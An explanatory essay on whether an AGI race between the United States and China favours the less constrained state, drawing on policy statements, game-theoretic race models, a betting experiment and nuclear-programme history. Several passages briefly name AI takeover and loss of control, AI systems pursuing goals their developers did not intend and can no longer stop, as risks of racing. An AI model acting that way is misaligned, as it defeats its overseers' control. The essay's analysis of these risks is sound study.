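# Does a race to build AGI favour the less constrained state, and should access to frontier AI be restricted?

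## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Frontier developers, the organisations whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached, work mostly in the United States and China. Since 2024 a growing number of American officials, executives and writers have described the two countries as rivals in a race to build AGI. Many of them add that a state whose developers face fewer democratic and legal constraints could build it sooner or more dangerously. Those who share this worry recommend conflicting responses. Some would loosen the rules at home, some would cut China off from advanced chips and models, and some would have the two countries agree on limits.

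### Why being first might matter

Few people in this debate expect progress to stop at AGI. An AGI could do AI research and produce models that are better at it, which could then produce better models still. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and it might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have dropped quickly since, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

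The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that superintelligence would confer one, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argues that because software can be copied, whoever has the first superintelligence would soon have billions of automated scientists and engineers. If they worked on weapons, they would make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of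 one to three years in superintelligence could be just as lopsided, and that a lead of months might be enough if self-improvement is fast enough.

The comparison is weakest on nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with swarms of tiny drones, and build interceptors for whatever was left. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They also cite other analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* likewise judges it unlikely that either country will hold a big enough lead for long enough to impose its values on the world. But a state can start racing merely because it suspects such a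 lead is possible. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reduce the case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is already racing or probably will. They reject the conclusion, but they reconstruct the argument fairly. None of the four assumptions concerns how tightly either state constrains its developers. Two further claims do, and speakers tend to conflate them.

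### The speed claim and the danger claim

The speed claim is that the less constrained state will reach AGI sooner. Aschenbrenner makes it in a parenthesis in Situational Awareness, with more conditions than most people who repeat it. In his scenario, China first steals an American system that can do AI research on its own. If the Chinese were then less cautious than the Americans, "they could race through the intelligence explosion more quickly". He counts both sensible care and unreasonable regulation and delay as caution. He also says the Chinese Communist Party might come to see AI as a threat and "impose stifling regulation", though he would not count on it.

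The danger claim is that AGI built by the less constrained state is more likely to end in accident, loss of control or abuse. Loss of control means AI systems pursuing ends their developers did not intend and can no longer stop. Abuse, by contrast, requires an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, distinguished the two in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States and China were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate everyone else. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out, and powerful AI may make abuse easier by removing that dependence. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, which would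 end coups.

Neither claim entails the other. China could reach AGI first because it is good at building power stations. Aschenbrenner reckons that in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects were held up by environmental review and permitting. Skipping the review gets a data centre running sooner but doesn't affect whether the model inside follows instructions. Conversely, a developer with too few chips could skip every safety test it can and still finish second, and its model could still escape control or be used by a police state.

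The claims overlap in one case, when a developer skips a precaution on the model itself, because that shortcut both saves time and adds risk. Most people seem to picture this case when they talk about a race to the bottom.

### Four meanings of "constrained"

A constraint here is anything that limits what a developer may do or how fast. That covers at least four things:

- safety precautions that a developer takes voluntarily, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it
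- legal rules, from AI statutes to the permits for a data centre
- political accountability, meaning the power of courts, legislatures, voters, the press or independent inspectors to expose and punish those who decide
- scarce resources, above all compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that training and running models takes

A state can be tightly constrained in one of these ways and loosely constrained in another. Rapley (2026) observes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that China has a formal regulatory framework for domestic AI, while the Trump administration has mostly reacted to events. China therefore looks more constrained than the United States by legal rules, but not by accountability. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes a country with "few remaining avenues for dissent", where it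 has become unlikely that anyone could talk Xi Jinping out of risking a catastrophic war.

Aschenbrenner's essay draws on three of the four meanings. His example of slow American power projects concerns legal rules, the stolen system that China runs with less caution mostly concerns precautions, and the dictator with a robot army concerns accountability. He may be right on all three counts. But we can't infer how Chinese engineers test models from evidence that Chinese officials approve power stations quickly, and much of the debate relies on that inference.

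### From an essay to federal policy

In June 2024, Situational Awareness argued that America should win the race by a wide margin, partly so that it could slow down if necessary. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-year lead would let the democracies stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get better assurances on safety, but that with a lead of only two months, fear of China would push them through at full speed. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" while the outcome is still open, because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He expects a deal to become possible once America is clearly going to win, because China would then have no better option and America could offer it non-interference and a share of the benefits.

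Amodei published a gentler version in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which proposed that democracies form a coalition, or "entente". Its leverage would come from "robust military superiority", a phrase quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, and from sharing the economic benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy works against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A writer in Current Affairs asked why anyone should feel reassured to see this power go to the American military under its present commander, a question about US accountability that the phrase "coalition of democracies" does not answer.

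The argument reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The recommendation was the first of 32 in that year's report, which all 12 commissioners voted for. The commission defined AGI more strictly than most, as systems that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It listed two specific actions under the recommendation: multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence-priority rating for the supplies they need. Both are meant to speed up development. Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead, that it gives time for safety, is not part of either.

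One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The fourth assumption above, that the other side is racing too, is the weak one. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

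By July 2025, winning the race was official US policy. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum), and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The race, which thirteen months earlier had been cited as a reason to build up a lead and use some of it for caution, was now cited as a reason to remove rules.

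### The dispute of September 2026

Around 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Breitbart event that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). This was a claim about how much is at stake, made before the main dispute began. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced models, with independent evaluation, safety standards and government regulation as further protections, according to 顏's *美財長要AI領袖「學會負責」* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews.

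The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on CNN that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (the word is from the headline of Murphy (2026), *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that there could be no moratorium, "Because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). But Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt. In the same remarks, Johnson did not object to companies slowing down by choice: "If they want to slow it down, they should." Yet if American delay hands China the lead, it does so whether Congress or a company's board ordered the delay. Johnson also said he favoured independent auditors and transparency from developers, which are constraints too, so he appears to oppose less regulation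 than his warnings about China suggest.

Bessent then took a similar position, saying that labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays these remarks from Reuters. He also told the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility", as *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported.

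Qi was writing for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese experts in the article saw little difference between the two American camps. "No company will actually slow down", said Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, who thought each firm wanted the others to stop while it continued. State media has good reason to publish that view, but Amodei gave it some support by also urging Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He admitted to CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China declined to slow down as well.

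### Three policies from one premise

The case for loosening American rules depends on a strong version of the speed claim. The rules must cause real delay, China must not face comparable delays, and the difference must be large enough to change who comes first. A one-month delay matters little to a country that is a year ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the worry about China jumping ahead if America slowed itself down was "absolutely correct", yet he did not conclude that America should drop its precautions. The danger claim gives deregulators limited support, because if skipping precautions makes AGI more dangerous in Chinese hands, it does the same in American hands. They can answer that a somewhat riskier American AGI is still better than a Chinese one, but that is a claim about accountability and abuse, and it needs separate evidence.

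The case for denying a rival chips and models rests instead on the danger claim. The main tool is export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or related services to another country. Supporting them doesn't require believing that China's looser constraints make it faster. Anthropic comes close to arguing the reverse, that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back and Washington should maintain that shortage. The policy makes sense only if the rival is close enough to be worth slowing and there is a reason to fear its success more than one's own. For a strict nationalist, any opposing state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a grave threat, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. This argument doesn't need the danger claim, but Beijing can make it about Washington too.

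The case for agreeing on limits starts from the danger of haste, which does not depend on which government is worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out how the situation looks to someone who favours racing, using made-up payoffs of which only the order matters. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is so risky that it is in nobody's interest. The payoff of 0 reflects a version of the speed claim, that whoever accepts constraints alone loses. The case for a treaty depends both on that claim and on haste being dangerous. An agreement also needs verification, a way to check that the parties are keeping it.

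The US government has taken limited steps to coordinate with China on AI while still talking about winning. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 it was preparing to offer China an emergency notification system for AI. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing an established dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence", in which the two governments would compare how they test advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) makes clear that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

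## In theory, does the developer that cuts corners win?

Skipping precautions saves time, but it wins a race only if the time saved is larger than the other side's lead. Game theorists have built simple models of this trade-off. The models don't estimate the actual gap between the United States and China, but we can use them to work out how small the gap would have to be for recklessness to decide the outcome, and how competition affects safety during the race.

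### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

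Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and write Δ for the leader's lead over the runner-up. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the more safety it chooses, the easier it is to undercut. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must accept safety slightly below s − Δ. That is also its chance of success if it wins, and so the value of winning. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

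s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 lowers that chance to 50%. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety.

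The speed claim finds little support here, because the most capable team always wins. If the runner-up is willing to cut corners, the leader has to cut them too, and the finishing order doesn't change. Competition changes only how likely the winner is to cause a disaster.

### Why knowing more can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

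A team that doesn't know how capable either side is thinks it has an even chance of winning. Dropping a precaution would raise that chance slightly, but it would also make a victory the team might have had anyway less safe, and with these numbers the gain isn't worth the added risk. Once a team learns that it is weak, it drops precautions because it has little to lose. This does limited harm, because a weak team wins only if the other team is also weak. When capabilities are public, the leader drops precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind, and close races are common even between strong teams.

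Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a draft of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), includes cases where public knowledge of capabilities leaves the competitors better off, so the 2013 result is no general argument for secrecy. In the draft, the eventual loser's conduct can also affect safety. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct matters more relative to the winner's, which the draft attributes to moral hazard.

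Although learning that a rival is close behind can push a developer to take risks, learning that the rival has stopped can let it stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each choose when to stop advancing. If a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, stopping alone is unattractive, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Those equilibria disappear when each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped.

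### A safety rule for one side only

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team can choose any level of safety. The debate about deregulation concerns a race in which regulation restricts one side's choice. The following illustration, which is not in their paper, changes the model in one respect to reflect this. A law requires the leader to keep its safety at or above some minimum, while its single rival faces no such law.

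The rival wins only if its score is higher:

rival's c − rival's s > leader's c − leader's s.

Moving the terms around gives

leader's s − rival's s > leader's c − rival's c.

The unconstrained rival wins only if the safety it gives up compared with the leader (the left side) exceeds its capability deficit (the right side).

Suppose the leader has capability 1.5 and the rival 1.0, and each scores its capability minus its safety. If the law requires safety of 0.4, a leader that does the minimum scores 1.1, and the rival loses even if it takes no precautions, because it scores only 1.0. If the law requires 0.8, the leader scores 0.7, and the rival can win with any safety below 0.3. At 0.25, for instance, the rival scores 0.75. Its safety is then 0.55 lower than the leader's, which more than makes up for its 0.5 deficit in capability, and its AI has a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

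But a rival that can win this way won't always choose to. With enmity at 1, losing is worth nothing to the rival, so it will take the gamble. With enmity at 0.5, letting the law-abiding leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while overtaking is worth less than 0.3, so the rival stays behind. In general, the rival overtakes only if the legal minimum for safety is higher than Δ/e, the capability gap divided by enmity, which is the level the leader would have chosen with no law. A lower minimum doesn't put the leader at a disadvantage, because it would be at least that safe anyway.

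Under a stricter law, the rival does win the race, but the risk of disaster can rise or fall depending on the numbers. With a gap of 0.5 and enmity of 1, an unregulated leader would run a 50% risk. A one-sided safety minimum of 0.8 lets the rival win with safety just under 0.3, which raises the risk to about 70%. If the gap is 0.2 instead, the unregulated leader would run an 80% risk because the rival is so close. A minimum of 0.9 then lets the rival win with safety just under 0.7, which lowers the risk to about 30%, because the leader can't answer each shortcut with one of its own. So, at least for accidents, the speed claim can be true while the danger claim is false. The calculation accounts for what the rival would do with a working AI only through the enmity term, e.

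All of this assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. If the reduction were small compared with the differences in talent and computing power, one-sided rules would rarely decide who wins. The illustration also covers only rules about the AI itself. Slow permits for power stations lower c instead. Speeding them up would give the leader a bigger lead and more room to be careful, so it is consistent to want both quicker permits and stricter model testing.

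Enmity is easier to change than capability, at least in theory. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to give away part of the profits if it wins. This makes losing less bad for each firm, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they all value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves. Starting from maximum enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that America offer China a share of the benefits has the same weakness.

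### When the laggard takes the bigger risk

A developer in Armstrong's model can calculate exactly who will finish first. Real projects fail unexpectedly, and a team that is behind may get lucky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, allows for this uncertainty in a race between two states.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e. Stafford and colleagues keep e below 1, so both states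 would rather lose than have a disaster.

Which state is more reckless depends on enmity and on how good the laggard's technology is. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's best version has little chance of working, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a gap between the two is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys before it knows how to do so safely. The leader may then take more risk as well, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because with more knowledge it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

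Stafford and colleagues compare the developer that is behind to a runner in a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating. The runner to worry about can still win, but only by cutting across the grass. Slowing a rival a great deal might therefore make it give up, but slowing it a little might make it desperate enough to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues warn against basing policy on this alone, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

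Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous in their model. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy at full power at every stage if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can wait, and above 20% the leader can too. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster, because both states would stop waiting. These figures describe the calmest equilibrium, which real states might not reach.

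Unlike Armstrong's model, this one gives some support to the idea that a laggard can win by cutting corners, which here means deploying early. It doesn't support the idea that a less constrained state does research faster, because both states in the model learn at the same rate. The recklessness comes from being behind, having a usable technology and hating to lose, not from the form of government, so a democracy in that position would face the same temptation.

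The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Merging firms, regulating their resources or adding a cautious public developer can help under some conditions.

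Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries of different sizes, not leaders with laggards, so their result doesn't show which of the two is more reckless. It does suggest that treating the race as one between two countries is too simple. An American company that skips a test may be worried about another American company, and no change in China's behaviour would remove that pressure.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies the same kind of reasoning to the governments of the United States and China. Standard investment theory predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will wait before committing. The two governments are doing the opposite, although both acknowledge that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

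### Rivals with equal ability

The Anh Han and colleagues published a different kind of race model in 2020, in which all developers start with equal capability. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play reduces its payoff by c and moves it forward one step. Unsafe play has no such penalty and moves it forward more than one step, but carries a risk of disaster. A developer that always plays unsafe must therefore beat one that always plays safe. This makes the speed claim true by assumption, and the open question is which behaviour survives.

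*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) sets out a two-player version of the race with specific payoffs. An unsafe step moves a player 1.5 times as far as a safe one. Each round, two safe players earn 1 point each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player ahead at the end gets 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. A winner that has always played unsafe then loses everything with probability p, and one that played unsafe in half the rounds loses everything with half that probability.

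The race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always play safe can expect 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect (1 − p) × 68. A lone unsafe player can expect (1 − p) × 121.6, and its safe opponent only 5.4. If players must stick to one behaviour throughout, these totals divide the possible values of p into four regions:

- Below about 13%, unsafe play wins out and both players are better off for it.
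- From 13% to about 51%, both would do better if both played safe, but each gains by switching to unsafe play.
- From 51% to about 92%, mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable, and what each player expects of the other decides between them.
- Above 92%, only safe play is stable.

The second region is the race to the bottom people usually have in mind. In the third, a player who trusts the other has no reason to cheat.

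The results change when players can react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one beginning with a safe step and the other with an unsafe one. Always playing safe is then not stable at any of the three risk levels they examine, because an opponent can take one unsafe step, play safe from then on and win by half a step at almost no risk. The stable strategies all begin unsafe at p = 10% and p = 60%, but at 90% the stable strategy is to begin safe and then copy. Against an unsafe opponent, a player who does this stays half a step behind for the whole race, which is the better position at that risk level because only winners face the lottery.

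That escape exists because a company whose product fails may ruin only itself. If the danger is an AI that nobody can stop, coming second does not protect a developer from it.

### What people did when they played it

Fernández Domingos and Han then had people play the game for money. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Participants played in pairs, each acting for a company in a race for technological supremacy. Each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. The race ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner's prize of 100 points was worth £2.

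The groups differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected that people facing a 90% maximum would play safe more often than people facing 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would be related to how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and their choices between gambles didn't predict what they did in the race.

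The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, because their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Participants in this group played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group is just significant in a direct comparison. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) However, 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level was no longer significant.

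The other player's behaviour did seem to matter. The odds that someone would play unsafe roughly doubled if their opponent had just done so. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect. In another of their analyses, which gives each pair its own baseline, the association is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance. Still, the finding is believable, because players often copy each other in experiments with repeated games of this kind.

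The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. The regressions show that players who had fallen behind were more likely to play unsafe, but only after rounds in which both players had played safe. Even then, the result's significance depends on whether the analysis includes the player's first move (p = 0.048 if it does, 0.113 if it doesn't). A simpler analysis includes both players' last moves but doesn't let the effect of race position vary with them. In that analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

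Winners played unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this, so it is not experimental proof that recklessness wins races. Both players take the same number of turns, and an unsafe turn moves a player further, so whoever finishes ahead must have played unsafe more often. The experiment included no differences in talent, chips or money that could have made a careful player faster.

The players were individuals, not states or companies, risking a few pounds of their own winnings, and they answered to no voters, regulators or party committees. The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves, but it can't show whether a less accountable government would be the first to act recklessly.

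### When racing stops being the dominant choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing in steps. They start with payoffs that favour racing whatever the other side does, then revise those payoffs three times.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
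| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| After counting the dangers of haste | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either | Race |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

The first revision makes mutual racing worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways in which AGI could lead to catastrophe. AI could take over because its goals differ from ours, people could misuse an obedient AI, or a state could start a war to stop its rival from building AGI first. Rapid disruption could also bring down one institution after another, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend solves only the first of these problems. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop however capable the AI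 is.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down delays safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that this research partly depends on frontier models. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And a test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI systems come to do most of the safety research, the time available will matter less than how much computing power developers set aside for it, although a race discourages them from setting aside much.

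Making mutual racing worse leaves both states worse off if they race, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race. A state still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing when the other races, and 4 instead of 3 when the other holds back.

The second revision reduces the reward for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominating a rival takes a lead of about 15 steps, so being one step ahead may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. The rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the gap gets that wide. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap faster, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

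They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, that is right, since racing alone and holding back together are both worth 3. But racing is still what game theorists call weakly dominant, because a state never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race.

Only the last revision changes that. Once a state gains more from mutual restraint than from racing alone, it does best to hold back if its rival does. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare if they doubt the others. With the numbers in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same. The exact figure means little, but trust now affects the decision,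 unlike in the first two versions.

The result depends entirely on this change in the ranking, which is also the part of the argument most open to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint because states could use it to share safety research, agree on testing and reduce the risk of war. A sceptic who thinks that such cooperation would fail, or that a state racing in secret would gain a decisive advantage, can put the old numbers back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, also disputes the usual framing and has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the probability of doom.

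Racing also remains the best reply to a rival that races, even in the last version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider the case unrealistic, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and can also use diplomacy or threats. Against a rival that is certain to race, restraint would be right only if both states racing were worse than losing. That might be true, because they point out that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's domination, but they leave this out of their numbers.

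All four versions give both states the same preferences, so they don't distinguish a constrained government from an unconstrained one. The difference would matter if it changed how leaders ranked the outcomes. For example, if Washington sees the contest as a stag hunt and Beijing sees it as a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, if it knows this, will do best by racing too. The same holds if the roles are reversed.

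## Have less accountable governments been faster at large technical projects?

Game theory can't show whether unaccountable governments are faster, because each developer's speed is an assumption in its models. The closest historical test is the atomic bomb, which both democracies and dictatorships tried to build, often in a hurry and in fear of each other.

There are good reasons to expect a dictatorship to be faster. A ruler who doesn't answer to courts, voters or the press can quickly move money, land and workers to a project and keep it secret, without the risk that a lawsuit will stop construction or an election will end the funding. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, cite an old argument that autocracies are better at coordinating resources. Their examples are China and Vietnam, where directing research from the top helped the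 countries catch up technologically faster.

The same freedom can slow a project. Engineers who fear prison hide delays. A ruler whom nobody can contradict may overrule experts on technical questions. Talented people leave, or the regime expels them. If the state allows only one team or one approach, no competitor exposes its mistakes.

### Time to a bomb

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compares 17 states that made a dedicated effort to build a bomb, leaving out those that merely explored the idea. He measures the time from when a government decides to build a weapon until it first tests one successfully, deploys untested weapons, or gives up.

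All seven nuclear projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. The later projects did worse even though much of the science had become public in the meantime. Hymans warns that all lists of nuclear projects are unreliable, but other lists show the same trend.

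Hymans doesn't sort the projects by whether the government was democratic. The times below run from his start date to the first test for six of the seven early projects. The seventh was Israel's, and Israel has never openly tested a bomb.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Democracy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Dictatorship |
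| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | Democracy |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | Democracy |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Dictatorship |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Democracy |

The four democracies took 6.25 years on average and the two dictatorships took 6.5. These averages show no sign of a large advantage for either side, but six cases are too few to rule out an advantage of a year or two.

Dictatorships look much worse after 1970. Libya, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria all failed to build a bomb, as did South Korea, then under military-backed rule, and North Korea needed 29 years to get one that worked. However, almost all the later projects began under authoritarian governments, so there is no group of later democracies to compare them with. Several democracies that could probably have built a bomb quickly never tried. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No.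 3*, a discussion of Hymans's book, reviewer Michael Chase says Japan and present-day South Korea would be likely to succeed. Not every project ended for technical reasons, either, since Israel bombed Syria's reactor before it was finished.

### Why the later projects failed

Hymans attributes the difference to how governments manage their scientists. In his account, a nuclear project goes well if the scientists and engineers have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal, usually out of national pride. Rulers who try to speed things up can easily destroy that autonomy and commitment.

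Whether politicians interfere in technical decisions depends largely on the state's institutions. Hymans borrows a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and professional norms discourage politicians from interfering. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power is personal, and officials expect the ruler to interfere. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he is likely to damage the project.

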